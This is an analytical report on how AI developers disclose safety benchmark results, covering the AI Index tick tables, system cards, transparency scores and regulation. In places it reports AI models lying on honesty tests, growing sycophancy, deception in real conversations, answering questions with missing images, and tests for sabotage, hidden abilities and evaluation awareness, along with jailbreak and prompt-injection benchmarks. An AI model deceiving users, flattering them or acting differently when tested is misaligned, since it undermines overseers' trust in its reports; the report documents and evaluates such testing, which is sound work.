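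The responsible AI table covered five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test for toxic language, and BOLD and BBQ test for social bias. The same five appear in a chart of how many research papers mentioned each benchmark, so the staff probably chose them for their standing among researchers. The table marked Llama 2 as having results on three of the benchmarks and Mistral 7B as having none. Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024) reported that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 all had results on TruthfulQA. None of the other four benchmarks had results from more than two developers.

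Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* listed among its main takeaways that robust and standardised evaluations of responsibility were "seriously lacking". The complaint was mainly about consistency. Four of the five developers had published at least two results, but they had chosen different tests, so customers couldn't compare the models. Nestor Maslej, who edited the report, told Axios that the lack of standardisation was clear, "but we don't know why".

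The 2025 tables covered seven models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok-2. The staff replaced nearly all the benchmarks, keeping only MMLU in the capability table, which shrank to six rows, and only BBQ in the responsible AI table, which grew to nine. The 2024 and 2025 percentages therefore describe almost entirely different tests. Stanford HAI wrote elsewhere in the 2025 chapter that TruthfulQA had had difficulty gaining wide use, although a year earlier it had been the most widely reported of the five responsible AI benchmarks.

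The 2025 AI Index Report concluded that developers agreed on which capability benchmarks to use, but not on which responsible AI benchmarks to use. Its tables support this, but OpenAI's two models accounted for 12 of the 17 ticks for responsible AI benchmarks, with six each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 had one each, and Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 had none.

For 2026, Stanford HAI took one model from each of seven developers: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Mistral 3 Large, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The chapter's first highlight in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is that "Responsible AI benchmarking is increasing" but not keeping up with advances in AI, yet the table has less than a third as many ticks as the year before. The highlight probably refers to the supply of safety benchmarks, which the chapter's overview describes as having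 expanded, and not to developers' use of them. In the text beside the tables, Stanford HAI writes that the gap "persists" and that most entries are empty, but doesn't mention the fall in ticks.

The AI Index found in 2024 that developers reported different safety benchmarks from one another, and by 2026 it found that they reported hardly any of the benchmarks listed.

### What the nine benchmarks measure

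The same nine responsible AI benchmarks appear in the 2025 and 2026 tables.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different social groups |
| HarmBench | How often a model complies with harmful requests under a standard set of automated attacks |
| Cybench | Whether a model working as an agent can solve challenges from hacking competitions |
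| SimpleQA | Whether a model answers short factual questions correctly, gets them wrong or declines to answer |
| Toxic WildChat | Whether a model avoids unacceptable replies to toxic messages taken from real conversations with chatbots |
| StrongREJECT | How much useful help a model gives with forbidden requests when someone tries to get around its safeguards |
| WMDP | How much a model knows about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause mass harm |
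| MakeMePay | Whether a model can manipulate another model into handing over money |
| MakeMeSay | Whether a model can steer another model into saying a secret codeword |

These benchmarks measure different things. BBQ, HarmBench, Toxic WildChat and StrongREJECT test how a model behaves, while Cybench, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test what it could do for someone with bad intentions, so a high score on those is a cause for concern. Developers may switch off a model's safeguards before testing dangerous abilities, as xAI did for Grok 4.1, to find out the most the model can do. SimpleQA tests factual accuracy and could just as well be in the capability table.

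Stanford HAI matches seven of the nine benchmarks to dimensions in its new framework. It puts four (HarmBench, Cybench, StrongREJECT and WMDP) under security, BBQ under fairness, SimpleQA under factuality and MakeMePay under human agency. It puts none under safety, even though the table's title is "Reported safety and responsible AI benchmarks". None of the nine tests whether a model deceives its developers or resists correction, and the framework's definitions don't cover these behaviors either.

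The list also favors OpenAI, which created SimpleQA, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, so it is not surprising that OpenAI's models had the most ticks in 2025. This also made the total fragile, because a large share of the ticks could disappear at once if OpenAI changed what it published.

### Why the count fell from 17 to 5

The capability list grew from six rows in 2025 to nine in 2026, while the responsible AI list had nine in both years.

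| Developer | Models, 2025 and 2026 | Capability ticks, 2025 | Capability ticks, 2026 | Responsible AI ticks, 2025 | Responsible AI ticks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 and GPT-4.5; GPT-5.2 | 6 and 5 | 8 | 6 and 6 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5; Gemini 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1; DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
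| xAI | Grok-2; Grok 4.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3; Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral 3 Large (2026 only) | – | 3 | – | 1 |

OpenAI accounts for 11 of the net 12 ticks lost. Six of those 11 disappeared only because the staff included two OpenAI models in 2025 and one in 2026, giving the other column to Mistral AI. The other five disappeared because GPT-5.2 has one tick, for StrongREJECT, while each of its predecessors had six. DeepSeek and Google lost one tick each, and Mistral 3 Large added one.

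With one model from each of the six developers that appear in both years, the count falls from 11 ticks in 2025 to 4 in 2026, out of 54 cells. That is still a large fall, but most of it comes from a single model. GPT-5.2 was also an update to GPT-5 rather than a new generation, and a company may run fewer tests on an update or leave out results that it thinks have changed little since the last release.

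#### The missing ticks for Grok 4.1

The empty column for Grok 4.1 is a mistake. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, dated 17 November 2025, five months before the 2026 edition came out, reports results on WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, all of which are on the Index's list. Grok 4.1 should therefore have as many ticks as Claude Opus 4.5, and the chapter's statement that only Claude Opus 4.5 reports more than two of the benchmarks is wrong.

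Adding those three brings the 2026 total to at least 8 of 63, or 13%. For the six developers that appear in both years, the comparison becomes 11 ticks against 7. Some of the other empty cells in either year could be similar omissions.

Grok 4.1 also runs against the general finding. In its model card, xAI published results for three benchmarks on the safety list and none of the nine on the capability list. One model card doesn't establish a trend, and because it is a safety document, the absence of coding and maths scores means little. But it does show that the reporting counts depend heavily on which documents the staff read.

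Stanford HAI hasn't published the rules for awarding a tick. The appendix to the 2025 chapter explains the paper count and two company surveys, and the 2026 appendix explains only the paper count. Readers can't tell whether the staff checked system cards, launch announcements, technical reports or all three, or when they stopped looking.

It is also unclear how the staff treat variants of a test. In the capability table, any of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU counts for one row, and either version of the science test GPQA counts for another. Each row of the responsible AI table names a single benchmark. If the staff applied those labels strictly, a developer would get a tick for reporting a revised version of MMLU but not for reporting a revised version of SimpleQA.

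A model's results can also appear in documents about other models. Llama 4 Maverick has no responsible AI ticks, but the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a Meta coding model, includes Maverick's scores on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP for comparison. Perhaps such a result shouldn't count, since few people looking up Llama 4 Maverick would find it, but a published rule would settle such cases.

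### Whether developers report less or report other tests

The staff updated the capability list for 2026 but not the responsible AI list. They dropped MATH-500, replaced the 2024 questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition, with the 2025 questions, and added four difficult tests: ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath, τ²-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. As a result, the capability tests listed for late-2025 models were mostly current, while the responsible AI tests dated from around 2024, except for one from 2021.

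The share of filled cells in the capability table dropped from 81% to 57% because the list of benchmarks got longer. The average number of benchmarks reported per model rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1, so the lower percentage doesn't suggest that developers became more reluctant to publish capability scores.

The lower percentage also makes it hard to say whether the reporting gap grew. The difference between the shares of capability and safety cells with a tick shrank slightly, from 54 percentage points to 49. But the ratio of the capability share to the safety share rose from three to seven, or to four and a half with xAI's missing results included.

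As a list of benchmarks ages, it will show fewer ticks even if developers test and publish as much as ever, because companies have good reasons to abandon old tests, including saturation. Stanford HAI raised saturation in 2024 as a possible cause of the inconsistent reporting, and warns in the 2026 chapter on technical performance that evaluations are "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure". The AI Index staff acted on that concern for capability tests but not for responsible AI tests.

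For example, models from three companies are practically tied on the biology part of WMDP (1,273 multiple-choice questions). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives Llama 4 Maverick 86.4% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. xAI reports 87% for both Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and 61% for human experts. All four models are far above that human baseline, and readers would learn very little from another score of about 87%. Chemistry scores still differ somewhat, at 84% for Grok 4.1, 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b, although the test may not have been run in the same way for both reports.

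Grok 4.1's card also shows where some of the reporting has gone. It names twelve tests that come from outside xAI, and only three are on the Index's list. The other nine include:

- AgentHarm, on whether a model working as an agent refuses malicious tasks
- AgentDojo, on whether an agent resists hostile instructions planted in material it reads
- MASK, on whether a model will state something it doesn't believe when a situation gives it reason to lie
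- the Virology Capabilities Test, on solving practical problems in a virology laboratory

Some of the worst results come from tests that the Index's table doesn't list. In its reasoning mode, Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of MASK questions, up from 43% for Grok 4, and its rate of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion) rose from 7% to 19%. These figures measure honesty far more directly than a MakeMeSay score does.

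xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which covers a later model, still includes WMDP, but its cybersecurity section uses CyberGym and HackerBench, neither of which is on the Index's list. If the Index keeps the same nine rows for another edition, xAI could lose its tick for Cybench without having published any less about hacking.

OpenAI may have moved in a different direction. For GPT-5.1, the model before GPT-5.2, it reported scores on what it calls Production Benchmarks, which test whether a model's output breaks OpenAI's own policies in categories such as harassment and personal data. These scores help compare OpenAI's models with each other. For example, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.747 on harassment, down from 0.815 for the equivalent version of GPT-5. But a score based on one company's policies is hard to compare with a competitor's.

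If developers replace old public tests with newer public ones, and several choose the same ones, their models can still be compared and the Index only needs to update its list. Outsiders lose that comparison if developers switch to private tests, however much the companies publish. xAI's card is evidence of the switch to newer public tests, and OpenAI's is evidence of the switch to private ones. Two cards are too few to show how much of the fall each switch explains, but they are enough to reject the simplest reading of the 2026 table, that companies had largely stopped publishing safety results.

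Developers still report different safety benchmarks, which was the original complaint in 2024. For example, xAI reports MASK, while OpenAI reports Production Benchmarks.

### How the choice of tests affects the gap

Even with an up-to-date list, comparing the two tables would not be quite fair. In 2025, Stanford HAI described the capability list as benchmarks used to evaluate major models, and the responsible AI list as prominent benchmarks that it then checked developers against. If the staff pick capability tests because developers use them, the capability table is bound to be fairly full, an advantage the responsible AI table does not have.

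A better comparison would use the same rule to choose both lists, such as taking the nine tests of each kind that appear in the most system cards. The reporting gap would probably remain, since it has appeared with three different capability lists and two responsible AI lists, but it might be much smaller. Such a table would also show whether any safety test has become a common standard, which is more useful to know and which a list fixed in advance can miss entirely.

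### What an empty cell means

An empty cell in Stanford HAI's tables doesn't necessarily mean that a developer did no testing. The 2024 chapter noted that all five developers mentioned additional internal tests, and the 2025 chapter said explicitly that the table didn't show neglect. In 2026, Stanford HAI wrote that the labs carry out internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment testing, but rarely disclose this work using shared benchmarks that outsiders can compare. Developers describe much of this work in their system cards.

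An empty cell can therefore mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, or published the result somewhere the staff didn't look. The second possibility is the most troubling, because a company could report only the tests on which its model looks good. Stanford HAI raised this concern in 2024, and Maslej suggested to Axios that some of the inconsistency "could be cherry-picking". The tables can't confirm this, because a company that hid a bad BBQ score and one that never ran BBQ both have an empty cell.

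According to the 2026 chapter, shared tests are less common for responsible AI than for capabilities partly because fairness depends heavily on context. A measure that suits hiring software may be wrong for a tool that helps doctors with diagnoses, so a single fairness score for a general-purpose model may not mean much. By contrast, Stanford HAI notes that the same tests of refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) can apply to nearly every model, but that developers vary widely in whether and how they report results.

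The argument about fairness is reasonable, but it explains few of the table's empty cells. BBQ is the only fairness test among the nine, so even if every developer had a good reason to skip it, that would account for just 7 of the 58 cells that the Index left empty in 2026. The other 51 are for tests of refusals, hacking ability, dangerous knowledge, factual accuracy and persuasion, most of which don't depend on whether a model is used in a hospital or a recruitment office. StrongREJECT tests the sort of behaviour that Stanford HAI considers easier to compare, and six of its seven cells are empty.

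Companies disagree about what a model should refuse. xAI says its policy is to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, but not requests that are merely sensitive or controversial. A stricter company might want its model to refuse some of those too. A shared test has to apply one standard, so a developer that deliberately chose a different one could score poorly even if its model behaves as intended. This gives companies a legitimate reason to prefer tests built around their own rules.

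Outsiders can't catch mistakes in a developer's internal tests. While preparing Grok 4.1's model card, xAI discovered that its earlier cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, although the test was supposed to cover six languages. The error was in the test's settings, and the public learned of it because xAI chose to disclose it. If the test had been a public benchmark, anyone with access to the model could have rerun it and noticed the discrepancy.

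Outside testers could also fill in many of the empty cells. According to Stanford HAI, the best-known public platforms for comparing models, such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Arena, mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images and other media. But a few projects, including HELM Safety, run the same safety tests on models from many developers.

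## What developers disclose outside the benchmark table

The documents released with four of the seven models in the 2026 table (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) report far more safety testing than the table, which gives those models four ticks across its nine benchmarks. They include two tests that all four companies ran but Stanford HAI doesn't list.

### The contents of four system cards

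xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is the shortest, at six pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long, and the company's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers extreme risks in more detail. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, is 26 pages long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 150.

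| Subject | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Production Benchmarks; adapted StrongREJECT | In-house automated tests and red-teaming | In-house refusal test; AgentHarm | In-house tests of chat, coding and computer use |
| Hostile instructions hidden in what a model reads | Two in-house tests | None in the model card | AgentDojo | Gray Swan benchmark; in-house attacks |
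| Honesty and deception | Deception in real traffic and in impossible tasks | Exploratory tests of stealth and situational awareness | MASK; sycophancy | False-premise questions; sycophancy; alignment audit |
| Social and political bias | Test of responses to male and female names | None in the model card | None | BBQ; political even-handedness |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology test; ProtocolQA; two unpublished sets | Virology test; LAB-Bench; expert red-teaming | Virology test; WMDP; BioLP-Bench; parts of LAB-Bench | Virology test; LAB-Bench; expert red-teaming; trial of how much the model helps people |
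| Hacking | Competition challenges; CVE-Bench; simulated networks | In-house "key skills" benchmark | Cybench; WMDP | Cybench; in-house suite |
| Outside testers | Irregular; Apollo Research | Unnamed specialist groups | None named | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The summary table leaves out a good deal, especially for Claude. Anthropic also tested whether the model would sabotage code, hide its abilities or behave differently when it suspected it was being tested.

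### Checking the ticks against the cards

Grok 4.1's card has results for three of the listed benchmarks, and Stanford HAI missed all three. GPT-5.2's card has results for only one, StrongREJECT. Stanford HAI gave it a tick, which was generous because OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into examples from its own tests and judged the answers by its own policies. OpenAI also removed every example that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. GPT-5.2's score of 0.975 in reasoning mode therefore can't be compared with another company's StrongREJECT score.

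Gemini 3 should probably have a tick for SimpleQA. Google reported in its Japanese launch announcement, *Gemini 3 による知性の新時代*, that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of OpenAI's test. Stanford HAI hasn't said whether revised versions count, but Claude Opus 4.5's column suggests that they do. It has three ticks, and Anthropic's card appears to contain only three benchmarks that could account for them: BBQ, Cybench and SimpleQA Verified.

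With that tick added, the 2026 total is at least 9 of 63 cells, or 14%. The total for the six developers that appear in both years fell from 11 ticks in 2025 to 8 in 2026. OpenAI dropped from six ticks to one, while the other five developers together rose from five to seven. The 2025 table may also be missing ticks.

The errors may all have arisen because companies publish results in different kinds of documents, so anyone who reads only one kind will miss some. Anthropic left capability results out of its previous five system cards and published them in launch posts instead. Google's SimpleQA Verified score is in a launch post, and xAI's safety scores are in a model card.

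### Two tests that all four developers used

The Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI used for Grok 4.1, comes from the non-profit SecureBio. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers practical skills in biology research, such as reading figures and working out why a procedure failed. All four developers reported results on some version of each test. None of the nine benchmarks on the Index's list has results for more than two of these four models.

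Two extra rows would therefore have added eight ticks for these models alone. Developers have moved some way towards a common standard for biology, but the Index's fixed list did not reflect this.

The scores are still hard to compare, because the companies altered the tests. xAI used only the text questions from the virology test, on which Grok 4.1 scored 61% and human experts 22%. OpenAI used 350 questions from a version that includes images, and all its models beat the same expert baseline.

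The difference is larger for ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about failed laboratory procedures. xAI kept the multiple-choice format, in which Grok 4.1 matched the human baseline of 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers and tested 19 scientists with PhDs on them. The scientists' median score was 42%, and every OpenAI model scored below it. The change of format could explain the whole difference in results, so a table that ticks ProtocolQA for both companies could lead readers to conclude too quickly that Grok had caught up with the experts and GPT hadn't.

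### Results that readers can't interpret

A developer can list many tests and still tell readers little about the results. For content safety, Google DeepMind reports only the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On text prompts the difference is −10.4%, presumably an improvement, since the company says the new model is safer overall. But without either model's rate, readers can't tell whether unsafe answers fell from 12% to about 2% or from 40% to about 30%. Google DeepMind also changed the tests, so readers can't directly compare these results with those in its earlier cards.

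Google DeepMind is more specific about extreme risks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of an in-house hacking benchmark and none of 13 in the second. The company concluded that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for hacking but not the level at which it would pose a severe risk.

xAI writes that honesty training reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, but it gives no figure for the model without that training. The only comparison in its card is with Grok 4, which lied less often. Readers have to take the benefit of the training on trust.

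OpenAI published an unflattering result in full. It removed the images from a set of chart questions and checked whether the model would still try to answer. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 tried to answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI blamed part of this on the model following formatting instructions too rigidly. In a large sample of real conversations, OpenAI's own monitoring found that deception fell from 7.7% for the older model to 1.6% for the newer one. These figures are more informative about deception than anything on the Index's list, but no other company reports equivalents.

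Some of Anthropic's tests were too easy to show much. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 requests in a test of malicious coding, and Anthropic says it is working on harder cases. In a more revealing test, based on the company's coding product, the model refused 78% of malicious requests without extra safeguards and 97% with them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's book-length card with Google's brief overview in *Claude Opus 4.5*. He complained that both companies, Google more often, described tests without publishing the results. Readers of a card can at least learn that such a test took place, which they can't tell from an empty cell in the Index's table.

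### System cards in 2026

xAI's reporting has changed the most. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any system card, although it said it had tested the model internally. The card for that model is dated 20 August. By April 2026, the company was assessing malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). In the card for Grok 4.5, however, xAI describes its main purpose as setting out the model's capabilities. It still reports some safety tests there, but the document has become closer to a product guide.

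OpenAI has moved further towards measures based on how people use its products. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without safeguards beyond the model's own training. GPT-5.2 had scored 0.859 for harassment on the Production Benchmarks. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of conversations, because OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks from difficult cases and designed the newer estimate to represent ordinary use. Both measures are useful, but a buyer would be badly misled by comparing one company's score on difficult cases with another's estimate for ordinary use.

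OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its staff's work. The model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Competitors could not repeat this test because the tasks are internal. OpenAI also warns in the full system card that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests can show.

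Developers do still share some tests, though. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench and 42.4% on another called ExploitGym. Anthropic reports results on both in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Two leading developers have therefore moved on to the same two hacking tests, neither of which is among the Index's nine. A model already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so even a list that Stanford HAI updated every spring would be hard to keep current.

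### A study of 186 release reports

Four cards from well-funded companies are a small and probably flattering sample. Reuel led a much broader study with Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations published after release, and they interviewed people who develop models. They looked for evidence on social impacts such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and working conditions.

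The study found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outside groups covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. But outsiders can't find out where training data came from, what a model cost or who did the content moderation. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

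The study supports the Index's general complaint with a far larger sample than seven models, although it isn't fully independent of the Index because Reuel worked on earlier editions. It is also narrower in one respect, since it covers social impacts, while most of the material in the four system cards concerns misuse, dangerous abilities and deception. Neither xAI's card for Grok 4.1 nor Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3 Pro has a score for social bias, which fits the study's findings. Developers could well be publishing more about weapons and hacking while publishing less about bias, and a single total for responsible AI would hide both changes.

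### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than the tick tables do. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators for each company's flagship model, each worth one point. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (including its risks and safeguards) and what happens after release. A company earns points for disclosing information, not for behaving well. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 therefore shows that it explained almost everything on the list, but not that its models are safer than those of xAI or Midjourney (an image-generation company), which both scored 14.

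The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI presents the last figure under the heading "AI companies grew less transparent this year". The change in the average differs from the changes in individual companies' scores, because the 2025 list added four companies and left out five from the year before.

| Companies | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 |
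|---|---|---|
| Nine scored in both years | About 55 | About 49 |
| Five scored only in 2024 | About 63 | – |
| Four scored only in 2025 | – | About 22 |
| All companies | 58 | 40 |

The average score of the nine companies that appear in both years fell by about 6 points, while the published average fell by 18. Roughly two-thirds of the published fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were included. The five that left include BigCode, an open research project that had the highest score in 2024, at 85. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored poorly.

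The remaining fall is due entirely to Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral AI, which dropped from 55 to 18. The average for the other seven companies rose slightly, but only because of large gains by IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and AI21 Labs each lost between 2 and 14 points.

Even those losses may not mean that the companies became more secretive. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and added new ones on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. Nobody has published scores for both years on the same indicators, so the effect of the revision is unknown. Drops as large as Meta's and Mistral AI's probably reflect some real decline in disclosure, but the evidence of a decline at most of the other companies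 is weak.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is better supported. The researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, and every developer they scored in both years gained points. But in 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Of the 19 companies they approached, 14 agreed to take part. The 2024 average covers only those 14 and includes new information they disclosed in the process. For 2025 the researchers also scored companies that had not cooperated, which made the average more representative but lower.

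### Whether developers should use the same tests

Supporters of shared safety benchmarks want to let buyers and regulators compare models and check companies' claims. Large customers can already do some of this. Microsoft, which sells access to models from many developers, ran its own evaluations. It reported in *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* that Grok 4.1 was less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered directly through its cloud service. xAI's card doesn't show this, because it compares Grok 4.1 mainly with Grok 4. A hospital or school without Microsoft's resources has to rely on published scores.

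One objection to public tests is that they lose their value once developers train their models on them, whether on purpose or because the questions are widely available online. Private tests can have the same problem. OpenAI took its two tests of hidden hostile instructions from the same data it used to train GPT-5.2. The model scored above 0.97 on both in reasoning mode, and OpenAI warns that the results don't show how it would perform against new kinds of attack.

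An outside body can also give every developer the same test questions while keeping them off the internet. OpenAI describes its SecureBio virology questions as "fully held-out", meaning they were kept away from the model during training. Sharing questions privately answers much of the objection, though it doesn't help if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

One argument for tailored tests is that they can be more realistic. OpenAI's figures on deception in real conversations describe what its customers encounter, which a general benchmark can't do. Companies also have different policies on what a model should refuse. There is a further argument for keeping weapons tests secret, because publishing the most revealing questions could help the people the tests are meant to stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says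 that standard methods help in comparing models' relative capabilities, while simulations of a particular threat depend on realistic scenarios.

Companies choose how hard their tailored tests are and can change them at any time. Google DeepMind and xAI warn that some of their latest scores can't be compared directly with those in earlier cards. Tailored tests can therefore be unreliable even for comparing a company's new model with its old one, which should be their strength. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by rerunning older models on its current tests and printing the scores side by side.

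Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts, and ran it on competitors' models as well as its own. It reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. Competitors may object that a Claude model does the grading, but they can rerun the test with a different grader.

Another option is to standardise the reporting instead of the tests. *STREAM* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, including what each one tests, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. With that information, readers would see at once that xAI and OpenAI had used different forms of ProtocolQA.

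On balance, shared tests make most sense for dangerous knowledge, hacking and clearly harmful requests, because the same questions are reasonable for every model. Developers already use outside tests for hacking in three of the four cards and for biology in all four, but they have not agreed on which versions to use or how to score them.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that companies must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the chapter sends a report on it to the European Commission's AI Office.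 The company must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so regulators may learn much more than the public.

The AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools". Of all the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring comparable tests. But neither the Act nor the code specifies a particular benchmark, and the code lets companies choose among up-to-date methods.

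California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed those risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. xAI says its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) complies with the law. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and a large developer that did the same today would probably be violating the law.

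SB 53 doesn't specify which tests companies must run or require them to run the same ones. It also covers only catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply without publishing anything about bias, privacy or ordinary factual errors.

The rules may nevertheless be making system cards more alike. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 has headings for all four of the EU code's risks, unlike its card for Grok 4.1. Google DeepMind's framework also covers weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, with misalignment as an exploratory area. If other developers follow, every card will cover the same subjects, but readers will still have no common scores to compare.

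Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make the companies' private results more believable, but neither deadline requires companies to publish those results or use the same tests as their competitors.

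## Safety scores from outside testers

Developers' own results are hard to compare, so the responsible AI chapter also reprints scores from outside groups that put the same questions to many companies' models. The 2025 edition used two sets of tests, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. In 2026, Stanford HAI kept HELM Safety, dropped AIR-Bench and added AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. All three mainly test how a chatbot responds to harmful requests.

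### HELM Safety

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released *HELM Safety* in November 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) first looked for results that developers or the tests' creators had published for 24 prominent models on five existing safety tests. They found full evaluations for only 17 of the 120 model-test pairs. They then ran all five tests on all 24 models.

| Test | Size | What it tests | How it is scored |
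|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Social bias | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, plus a bias score |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Plainly harmful requests, such as those involving self-harm or child abuse | A language model judges harmfulness |
| HarmBench | 321 prompts | Harmful requests combined with attempts to get around safeguards | A language model judges harmfulness |
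| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attacks | Conversations in which someone tries to draw out harmful replies | A language model judges harmfulness |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | Whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers safe ones that sound alarming | A language model judges helpfulness and harmfulness |

The HELM Safety tests cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Kaiyom and colleagues based this list on companies' rules about what customers may do with their models, so "deception" means helping a person deceive someone else. The tests don't check whether a model deceives its own users or developers.

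Each test produces a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour, and the overall result is the plain average of the five. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI puts most models from 2024 and 2025 between 0.90 and 0.98 and describes the gap between the best and the worst as very small. However, the chart shows only 25 of the 37 models from those two years in that range. The other twelve go down to 0.63, the score of DBRX, which the software company Databricks released in March 2024. Even among models from 2025, Grok 4 scored only 0.84, slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023.

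The top scores, though, have stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, led the previous edition's chart with 0.977. A year later, o3, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 led with 0.98. HELM Safety can still separate Grok 4 from GPT-5, but it is saturated for the leading models. Stanford HAI describes these models as "converging on a safety ceiling" and adds that the tests may be too coarse to show meaningful differences. The second explanation is better supported, since a score can't go above 1 however much safer a model becomes.

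### What a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 means

Small differences near the top of a scale can matter more than they seem to. If the HELM Safety score were a pass rate, a model scoring 0.95 would fail 5 times in 100 and a model scoring 0.98 would fail twice, or 60% less often. Because the scores are rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from 44% to 73%.

The score is the mean of five tests, not a pass rate. Suppose a model gets 0.75 on BBQ, a test of multiple-choice questions about social groups, and 1.00 on the other four tests, for a mean of 0.95. If its successor gets 0.90 on BBQ and the same scores on the rest, the mean rises to 0.98, even though the new model scores no better on dangerous requests.

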